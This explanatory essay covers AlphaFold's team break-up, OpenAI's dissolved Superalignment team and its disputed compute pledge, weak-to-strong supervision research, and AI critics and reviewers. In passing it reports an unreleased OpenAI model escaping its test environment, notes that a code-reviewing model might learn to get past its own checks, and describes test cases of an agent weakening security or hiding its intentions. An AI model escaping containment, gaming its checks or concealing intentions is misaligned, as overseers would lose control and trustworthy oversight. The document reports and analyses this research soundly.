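AlphaFold's second version dominated CASP, a test of protein structure prediction, in 2020. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. In 2024 John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The third version, released the same year, also predicted how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs.

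Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind's researchers had picked a problem with a clear test of success, on which they could "genuinely show themselves" as well as the world whether they had succeeded. Few research lines have such a test, and safety research has nothing comparable. CASP also had an advantage over Foghorn's cost target, because people outside the company set the questions and marked the answers.

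### How the AlphaFold team came apart

The Financial Times reported in late July 2026 that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. Some now work on projects built around Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Another group went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

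DeepMind confirmed the moves. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, a spokesperson added that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The two descriptions are compatible if the team shrank gradually from 2025 or before. The team was absorbed with no single closing date, so it is hard to say who decided what. The headline of Moon (2026), *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, overstates what happened, since the public database and the prediction server stayed online.

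Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years, and both companies confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are to join him. The team's break-up began before these departures. Earlier in 2026, Jumper and Adler had moved to "Code Strike", an internal group that Google assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Google had moved a Nobel laureate in chemistry to software, and within months he left for a competitor that had recently launched a product for biology and drug discovery. Jumper may have had other reasons, but the sequence illustrates the risk of reassigning specialists to whatever project needs staff.

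Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School whose group's methods helped lead to AlphaFold, saw nothing odd in the decision. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. But DeepMind continued the work after its 2020 CASP result and released another version of AlphaFold in 2024, so success alone cannot explain why the team broke up when it did.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, gave the Financial Times a reason that fits the dates better. For nine years the lab had organised its projects around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is also building Gemini-based systems that can assist scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. This suggests that AlphaFold's success made the team easier to give up, and that competition over general models created other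 work for its members. DeepMind made the same kind of choice as OpenAI, which twice preferred general methods to a dedicated robotics team.

### Why outside scientists were not alarmed

The AlphaFold team had already given away most of what other scientists needed. Its database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, which researchers have used in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. In 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and made the trained model available for academic research. Independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions. Moult doubts that the break-up will make the work much less useful, "because other people are now doing it, too".

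Moult and Marks are only two scientists, and Moult helped create the competition that AlphaFold won. Their argument is still strong, because the database and the rival versions exist regardless of DeepMind's motives. Everyday Robots left published papers, but a university would have needed a fleet of robots to continue its work.

Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside the company because it brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, Reuters (2025) reported. The news agency based its account on talks with over 30 people who had worked at DeepMind or invested in it, and with dozens more elsewhere in the industry. They described Hassabis as a visionary whose pursuit of advanced AI and desire for control had at times worked against Google's profit interests. The free release protected the research from the loss of its team, but it probably also weakened the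 commercial case for keeping that team.

CASP's verdict also covers only part of the subject. The global distance test compares one prediction with one measured shape, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. Researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to a protein as it changes. Many proteins also work as parts of larger molecular machines, which adds to the difficulty. Moult speaks of "a whole string of these problems". Isomorphic Labs has a commercial reason to study binding, since drugs work by binding, but it has less reason to publish everything it learns. The break-up may therefore matter more for these questions than for the one AlphaFold answered.

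### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August, about a week after the news about AlphaFold, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge and now reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of AI and its use in science. Hassabis wrote that the decision was his own.

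People inside the company described more pressure than that. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report based on accounts from seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, tied the reorganisation to Google's effort to overtake its rivals. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind must move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it trailed competitors in internal tests of areas such as coding. Two sources said managers told staff on 6 August that some teams would move from DeepMind into Google proper.

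The new leadership cannot have caused the AlphaFold moves, most of which came earlier, but the leadership change and the moves are both consistent with Alphabet putting Gemini first. When Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in 2023, it was cutting costs after a fall in profit. By 2026 it was spending so heavily on data centres and other infrastructure that its cash flow turned negative for the first time, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports.

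Some long-term research is moving outside Alphabet with its support. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team would have room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

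## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, a new group that would work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company gave the team four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team. Several people who worked on or near the team say it had received only a small part of the promised computing power, though they disagree about when the shortage began. OpenAI has since described the pledge in different terms.

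### The plan of July 2023

The team worked on how people could supervise superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Labs make models helpful and safe largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. A person can check a short summary, but nobody could reliably check a million lines of very complicated code, or know whether the model that wrote it was answering questions about it honestly. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike concluded that existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, which they thought could arrive within the decade.

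The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI could then run on vast amounts of compute to align more powerful systems. To build it, they needed a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using other AI systems to help judge them. They then had to check the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in its internal workings. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks detected them.

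Sutskever and Leike called the four-year goal incredibly ambitious. They would consider the problem solved when their evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers, which is a softer standard than CASP, the protein-structure prediction test that AlphaFold passed.

OpenAI made the compute pledge twice in the same announcement. It first introduced the team and promised 20% of the compute secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same share, "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence. There it called the team its chief basic research bet and added that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. A reader could fairly conclude that the compute was for controlling future systems and that much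 of it would go to the new team, but it was unclear how OpenAI would count that compute.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Researchers in 2023 had no superhuman model to practise on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model and the superhuman system with a large one. The researchers first fine-tuned the small model (trained it further for a particular task) on questions with correct answers. This weak supervisor then answered a fresh set of questions. The researchers fine-tuned the large model on those answers alone, mistakes included, and measured its accuracy. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

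If the large model only copied its supervisor, it would score no better than the supervisor. The team hoped it would score higher because a large pretrained model has already learned a good deal about most tasks, so the supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use.

The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the large model achieved:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

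Suppose the small model answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the large model, with perfect supervision, answers 90%. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. The result would be 0 if the large model only copied the small one and 1 if it reached 90%. The measure doesn't show how wide the gap was, so scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, although a one-point gain might be noise.

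The team ran the experiment on 22 sets of language questions (on subjects such as ethics and common sense), on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling for ChatGPT. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and its predictions are then used in place of human judgments during reinforcement learning. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

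| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | Best remedy | Gap recovered with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level | Reward the large model for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Pass labels up through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for the largest models |
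| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Fine-tune first on the conversations, without the human preferences | 10 to 20 percentage points more |

None of the remedies worked in every setting. The confidence method changed the training objective to also reward the large model for keeping its own answers where they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the model being trained was smaller, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

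In chess, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap under the same supervisor. The researchers therefore built a chain in which the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled them for the next, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. Sutskever and Leike had a similar chain in mind for superintelligence, with each aligned system helping to align a more capable one. In early trials, however, chaining models helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

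Reward modelling was the task closest to how labs align their models, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues could raise recovery to 30% or 40%, but only by using the correct answers to find the best point to stop training. A person supervising a superhuman system would not have those answers. They concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they presented their remedies as proofs of concept, which they did not recommend deploying.

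### Reasons to discount the results

A student model that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly reproduces every error and recovers none of the performance gap between them. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student began to copy its errors early in training. On reward modelling, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had been through the data once. Stopping training at the best point would have increased the share of the gap recovered on language questions by about 15 percentage points.

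Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, which looks encouraging for supervising superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues warned that this might not last, because their models had learned from human writing and had little practice in predicting the mistakes of small AI models. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to give the answer a human would give, even when it could give a better one.

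The large models had also been trained, at least indirectly, on many of these tasks, because their pretraining data contained people's answers to similar questions. No such examples exist for superhuman abilities, so these may be harder to draw out. The team tried once to remove this advantage by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, which is encouraging, though recognising what is in a photograph is well within human ability.

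*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some of these results a theoretical basis. It sets upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor must do well on new questions and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. The student must not train on the labels for too long. Both conditions fit what the OpenAI team had seen, but the first may be hard to meet when humans supervise superhuman models, the original purpose of the research, because human judgement of superhuman work may be both inaccurate and overconfident.

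The experiment suited a team with few chips. Burns and colleagues saw an advantage in the fact that anyone could run it with any pair of models, without access to the most expensive ones or waiting for human judges, and they released their code. The plan for an automated researcher would have needed far more computing power, since the team would probably have had to try its training methods on OpenAI's best models. The paper is therefore poor evidence that the team had enough compute, and it may instead show what researchers could do without it.

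### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave the first detailed account of the shortage, four days after Leike announced his resignation. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

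OpenAI reviewed each team's compute every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" capacity, extra time on chips for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests even though its total use was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

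OpenAI's four-year pledge covered 16 quarterly budgets, but the company had not publicly committed to setting aside computing power in any particular quarter. Managers could give the chips to more urgent work each quarter and still intend to make up the difference later. A pledge like this can protect long-term research only if someone enforces it in each quarterly budget.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever expressed regret and left the board. Five sources said the team's access to compute worsened after this. With Sutskever gone, the team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its share. A sixth source disagreed, saying the team had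 been short of compute from the beginning.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened after November. But they point to different causes. If the shortage began in November, Altman's return and Sutskever's absence would explain much of it, and the team might have received its chips without the board crisis. If it began in July, OpenAI had made a promise without budgeting for it. Leike complained about "the past few months", which fits what the five said, but later reporting on what Murati told him, if accurate, supports the sixth.

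### What 20% could have meant

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the commitment coming in the fourth year. The method matters a lot because OpenAI's total compute was growing so fast.

If we count the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units, 20% of it is 20 units. We assume that the company used 100 units in the first year and that its total use then tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The tripling is a guess, but a fairly modest one for part of the period, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025.

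| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI uses | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, 1 a year and then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total use. The work receives 800 units over four years on the widest reading and 20, a fortieth as much, on either of the two narrowest. Read literally, OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" rules out the widest reading, because compute the company bought in 2025 was not secured in July 2023. Many people nevertheless understood the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and "20%" was the part headlines repeated.

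By the fourth year, 20 units would be less than three days of OpenAI's computing. In 2023, a researcher with those units could have used a meaningful share of the company's chips to find out which ideas worked. The same units would provide just as many calculations in 2027, but the experiments worth running would have grown with the models. If the company waits, a pledge of a fixed quantity therefore becomes much easier to keep, but the computing is much less useful to researchers.

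The figures in the table also depend on what "secured" covered. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for chips that would arrive later, it had secured more compute than it used in the first year. If it had secured 200 units, the pledge would be 40 units, and spreading them evenly would give the work 10% of the first year's compute.

### One to two per cent

In April 2026, a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They said that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. thezvi quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter commentary on the profile. Tech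 Brew also reported the figure, but took it from the profile, so its report is not independent evidence.

The team lasted only ten months, so the relevant column is the first year's. A share of 1% to 2% is far below 20% and well below the 5% that an even spread would require, so it fits only a plan that left most of the compute for the end. On the assumptions above, the team would have used between 0.8 and 1.7 of its 20 units, or about 4% to 8% of the pledge in 21% of the time. If the reported share counts chips, the real amount of computing would be even lower because the hardware was old.

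OpenAI had until July 2027 to keep its promise, but the profile gives a reason to doubt that it meant to catch up. When Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic and told him to stop pressing the point. An executive planning a large allocation for later would presumably have mentioned it.

Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion, or at least $250 million a year. In 2024, $250 million would have been about 3.6% of the roughly $7 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on compute. That share falls between those for the first and second years of the even spread, so the simple model is roughly right. The $250 million was also about half of what OpenAI spent that year on the final training runs of its released models, which gave managers short of chips a reason to regret the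 promise.

OpenAI also had a reason to make the promise, because a public commitment to safety helped it keep researchers who cared about the subject. According to the New Yorker profile, Altman had talked of endowing a prize for alignment research before he came to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike told the magazine's reporters that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". The commitment helped with retention from the day it was announced, long before OpenAI was due to provide any of the computing power.

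Both accounts rely on people's recollections rather than an audit. Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, since the team had only about 25 members, and people who lose a dispute over resources tend to remember it as unfair. Still, the two accounts appeared two years apart and agree on the main point. OpenAI has disputed details but has not published records of how it allocated computing power, which would settle the matter.

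### The resignations and the dissolution

Sutskever had done no work at OpenAI since the board crisis, according to Kahn's sources, but remained an employee until May 2024, when the company announced his departure. Leike announced his resignation on 17 May. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months.

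OpenAI closed the team by absorbing it into other groups immediately after both leaders left. Their resignations made the team easy to close, but the company's earlier decisions had helped cause those resignations, since Leike left partly over the shortage of compute.

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for compute, and had found it harder and harder to do its research. These posts deserve more weight than the anonymous accounts because Leike put his name to them and had co-led the team. They are also milder, since he did not give a percentage or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

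Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work on making future models safe.

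The Superalignment team differed from Altman and Brockman over which systems to study, not by favoring theory, since its main paper consisted of experiments. Altman and Brockman wanted to learn from the models that OpenAI was about to release, while the team had built artificial situations to imitate models that did not yet exist. If supervision fails only once a model surpasses its supervisors, as Sutskever and Leike argued, testing the next product cannot fully replace the team's work. But OpenAI could reply that artificial situations may mislead, as Burns and colleagues had said of their own.

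### The case for folding the team into research

OpenAI presented the absorption as an improvement, saying that it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them separate. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, written two weeks after the resignations, Holmes took seriously the possibility that the change was an improvement. Holmes also thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

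The argument for the move is stronger for this team than it might be for others, because independence had helped it so little. The team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, and by most accounts it still could not get the chips. A safety researcher who works with the people training the next model can add an experiment to a run that already has a budget. Product teams use reward modelling, where the weak-to-strong method did worst, all the time, so they would have the data and a motive to improve it. If a safety method works only in a separate group's experiments, someone still has to persuade the model builders to adopt it.

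Under this arrangement, nobody is responsible for checking whether the problem OpenAI had given itself four years to solve will be solved on time. A researcher in a product group can improve this year's reward model and never test how supervision fails when the model knows more than its judges. A manager will naturally prefer that improvement because it counts as both safety work and product work. Folding the team into other groups might have helped the methods it had already developed, but it was less likely to produce the automated alignment researcher unless OpenAI kept a budget and a responsible person for that goal.

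### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The first of their 12 questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment on compute. They asked what steps it was taking if it did, and what percentage of its compute it devoted to AI safety research if it did not. They also asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent agreements forbidding employees to criticise it.

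The senators described the pledge as "20 percent of its computing resources" for AI safety research, omitting the phrase "secured to date" and any mention of superintelligence, which made their question easier to answer. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter on 31 July that the company continued to uphold its promise, which covered safety-related research over several years. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, not to one team. Altman wrote on X the next day that "at least 20% of the computing resources" would go to safety work throughout OpenAI.

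OpenAI is right that it never strictly promised the whole 20% to Superalignment, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. In that announcement, however, the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models as additional. By 2024, any safety effort in the company seemed to count. Altman's post also left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023. Taken on its own, the post amounts to a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, forty times as much as the narrow reading, but for a much wider range of purposes. Neither Kwon's answer on the pledge nor Altman's post gave the share that OpenAI had used so far.

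Events in August 2026 made it clearer why the purpose of the promised compute matters. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The company said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The match with the 20% in the old pledge is a coincidence. An overhead of 20% on every job would be 20 / 120, or about 17%, of total compute. OpenAI could count all of that under the pledge's 2024 wording and come close to its target without running any experiments on supervising superhuman systems. It could count little or none of it under the 2023 wording, because OpenAI then listed work such as monitoring current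 models separately.

Monitoring may well be a more urgent use of the chips than research when models are escaping from tests. It also needs more computing power as the number of jobs it covers grows, which justifies its share of each quarter's budget, whereas a research team has to argue for its share.

### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it had violated its charitable mission, and the case came to trial in 2026. The trial might have cleared up the dispute over compute, since executives can be forced to answer questions under oath. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the case narrower. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

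Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports. This is sworn evidence of how a co-founder and former chief scientist ranked the work, though he had led the team and had since started a rival lab. His testimony does not help establish how many chips the team had or who refused to give it more. Those claims still rest on the anonymous accounts, Leike's posts and what Leike later told The New Yorker.

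The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Because the suit concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

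## What became of Superalignment's researchers and projects

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, but three of its projects continued, one inside OpenAI and two at Anthropic. By 2026 both companies had published new results. The later researchers reused published ideas but rebuilt most of the tools. They also concentrated on problems where they could use a score to tell whether a method works, whereas OpenAI had set up the team to prepare for work that people cannot reliably score.

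### Where the researchers went

Papers, personal pages and press reports show where some of the roughly 25 members went. More of them went to Anthropic than anywhere else. Jan Leike moved there, as did Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the first three names on the team's weak-to-strong paper. Ilya Sutskever founded a rival lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders had also left by May 2024, according to Gizmodo.

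Others stayed at OpenAI. Six weeks after the dissolution, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which they described as joint work of the team's scalable oversight group. Scalable oversight means training models that help people judge other models' output. The paper marks only Leike, among its six authors, as having done the work before leaving OpenAI, so the other five were apparently still there. One of them, Maja Trębacz, was still publishing from OpenAI in April 2026.

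Several of those who moved soon moved again. Izmailov's speaker biography, *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), lists work on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, a job at Anthropic and a professorship at New York University from autumn 2025. In 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Duncan reports in *Sources*, published by the Washington Post, that the White House pushed Burns out after four days.

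John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to deepen his "focus on AI alignment". Six months later, Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. A lab that hires a departing researcher may therefore be able to draw on that person's knowledge for only a few months.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

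In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he estimated about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers remained, a loss of nearly half.

The estimate was the count of one former insider, Kokotajlo, who published no list of names. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, so the public record accounts for most of the 14. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but gave no different figure. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but OpenAI could easily have corrected a badly wrong number.

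The 30 people were everyone Kokotajlo regarded as working on AGI safety, not the Superalignment team specifically, and someone else might have counted differently. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired later. Kokotajlo said that some former members of the team had moved to groups where they could do similar work, so a person who stayed at OpenAI may or may not have kept the same project.

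A head count also gives a new graduate the same weight as a research director. Lempel raised this problem in an online discussion of an earlier wave of departures from OpenAI to Anthropic. Four of the seven members of one OpenAI safety team had stayed and none had gone to Anthropic, but Lempel thought the result might differ if the count weighted people by seniority and included those outside technical safety teams. Both of Superalignment's leaders left in 2024, so the 47% probably understates how much experience OpenAI lost.

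Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". If he is right, OpenAI had no single moment when it could have negotiated to keep the group together.

### AI critics at OpenAI

Of the three projects, AI-assisted evaluation continued with the least disruption, because some of the people and all of the infrastructure stayed in one company. McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write comments on errors in code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings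 to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's rating + weight × number of passages criticised

A larger weight produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique, though better reviewers surely exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

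In OpenAI's announcement, McAleese and Trębacz said they planned to scale the work and put it into practice. Seventeen months later, in the effort's next major publication, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had been unsuitable for deployment because it had been built for simpler tasks. The new reviewer could read a whole code repository and run programs, while CriticGPT received only a question and an answer.

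Trębacz and colleagues also changed what the reviewer was trying to achieve. CriticGPT's developers had wanted critiques that were as complete as possible without too many invented bugs. The Codex team accepted that its reviewer would miss more bugs so that engineers would trust the comments it did make. A comment was worth showing if this quantity was positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

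Suppose catching a serious bug saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 27% chance of being correct. If the bug is minor and catching it saves only 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 80%.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. With less computing time, the reviewer also lost accuracy faster on model-written code than on human-written code. These differences are worth watching because the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure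 whether the model is learning to get past its own checks.

In April 2026 the same group extended the approach from code to actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a decision. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of the refusals ended with a question to the user. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an overeager agent tried something harmful, such as weakening security or moving data it should not have.

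This is a substantial line of work, and it has reached far more users than most alignment research. But Trębacz and colleagues wrote of the code reviewer, "This work is not about preparing for a distant future," and warned that Auto-review would not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Superalignment existed to deal with that future and that kind of model. Trębacz still presented the code reviewer as scalable oversight in a later talk. That describes the method fairly, but the work has a shorter time horizon than Superalignment had.

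Researchers elsewhere have taken up critics too. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics helped six coding agents solve more problems on a standard software test, raising the share solved by 5.6% to 16.0%. Even this outside work relied on a large lab's model, because the critics learned from examples written by one of Anthropic's Claude models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI code checking, still credits McAleese and colleagues with the first measurements of how false alarms increase as a critic comments more.

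### Weak-to-strong supervision at Anthropic

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong paper, in which large models learned from small models' flawed answers. Theorists then worked out bounds on the method, and other groups proposed alternatives to it. Anthropic's largest published continuation of the work appeared in April 2026, almost two years after the team closed.

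Leike and Kirchner co-wrote the new study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Wen, Qiu and others. It kept the 2023 problem and its measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, and used the earlier paper's method as a baseline. The team had to choose new models, assemble new data and build a new test environment. OpenAI's experiments had used the GPT-4 family, which outsiders cannot retrain freely. The new study used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about half a billion and four billion parameters.

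The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI's team had done worst on this kind of task, rarely recovering more than 20% of the gap. Two researchers on the Anthropic study spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% at best. The models and data differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that more than two years of human work had not solved the problem.

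Wen and colleagues then gave the task to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and posted its findings to a forum that the others could read. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the best method had recovered 97% of the gap. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents improved faster when researchers started each one in a different direction, because agents without an assigned direction soon settled on a few similar ideas.

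One of the better methods shows how such gains are possible. It estimates how reliable the small model is on each type of question and combines that with the large model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule:

P(answer is right, given the small model's label) ∝ P(label, if the answer is right) × P(answer is right)

Suppose the large model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, and the small model chooses B. If the small model is right 60% of the time on such questions, A still has a 61% chance (0.28 / 0.46), and training should lean towards A. If the small model is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 21%. The method, which recovered 78% of the gap, trains the large model on these corrected labels, then repeats the estimate with the improved model.

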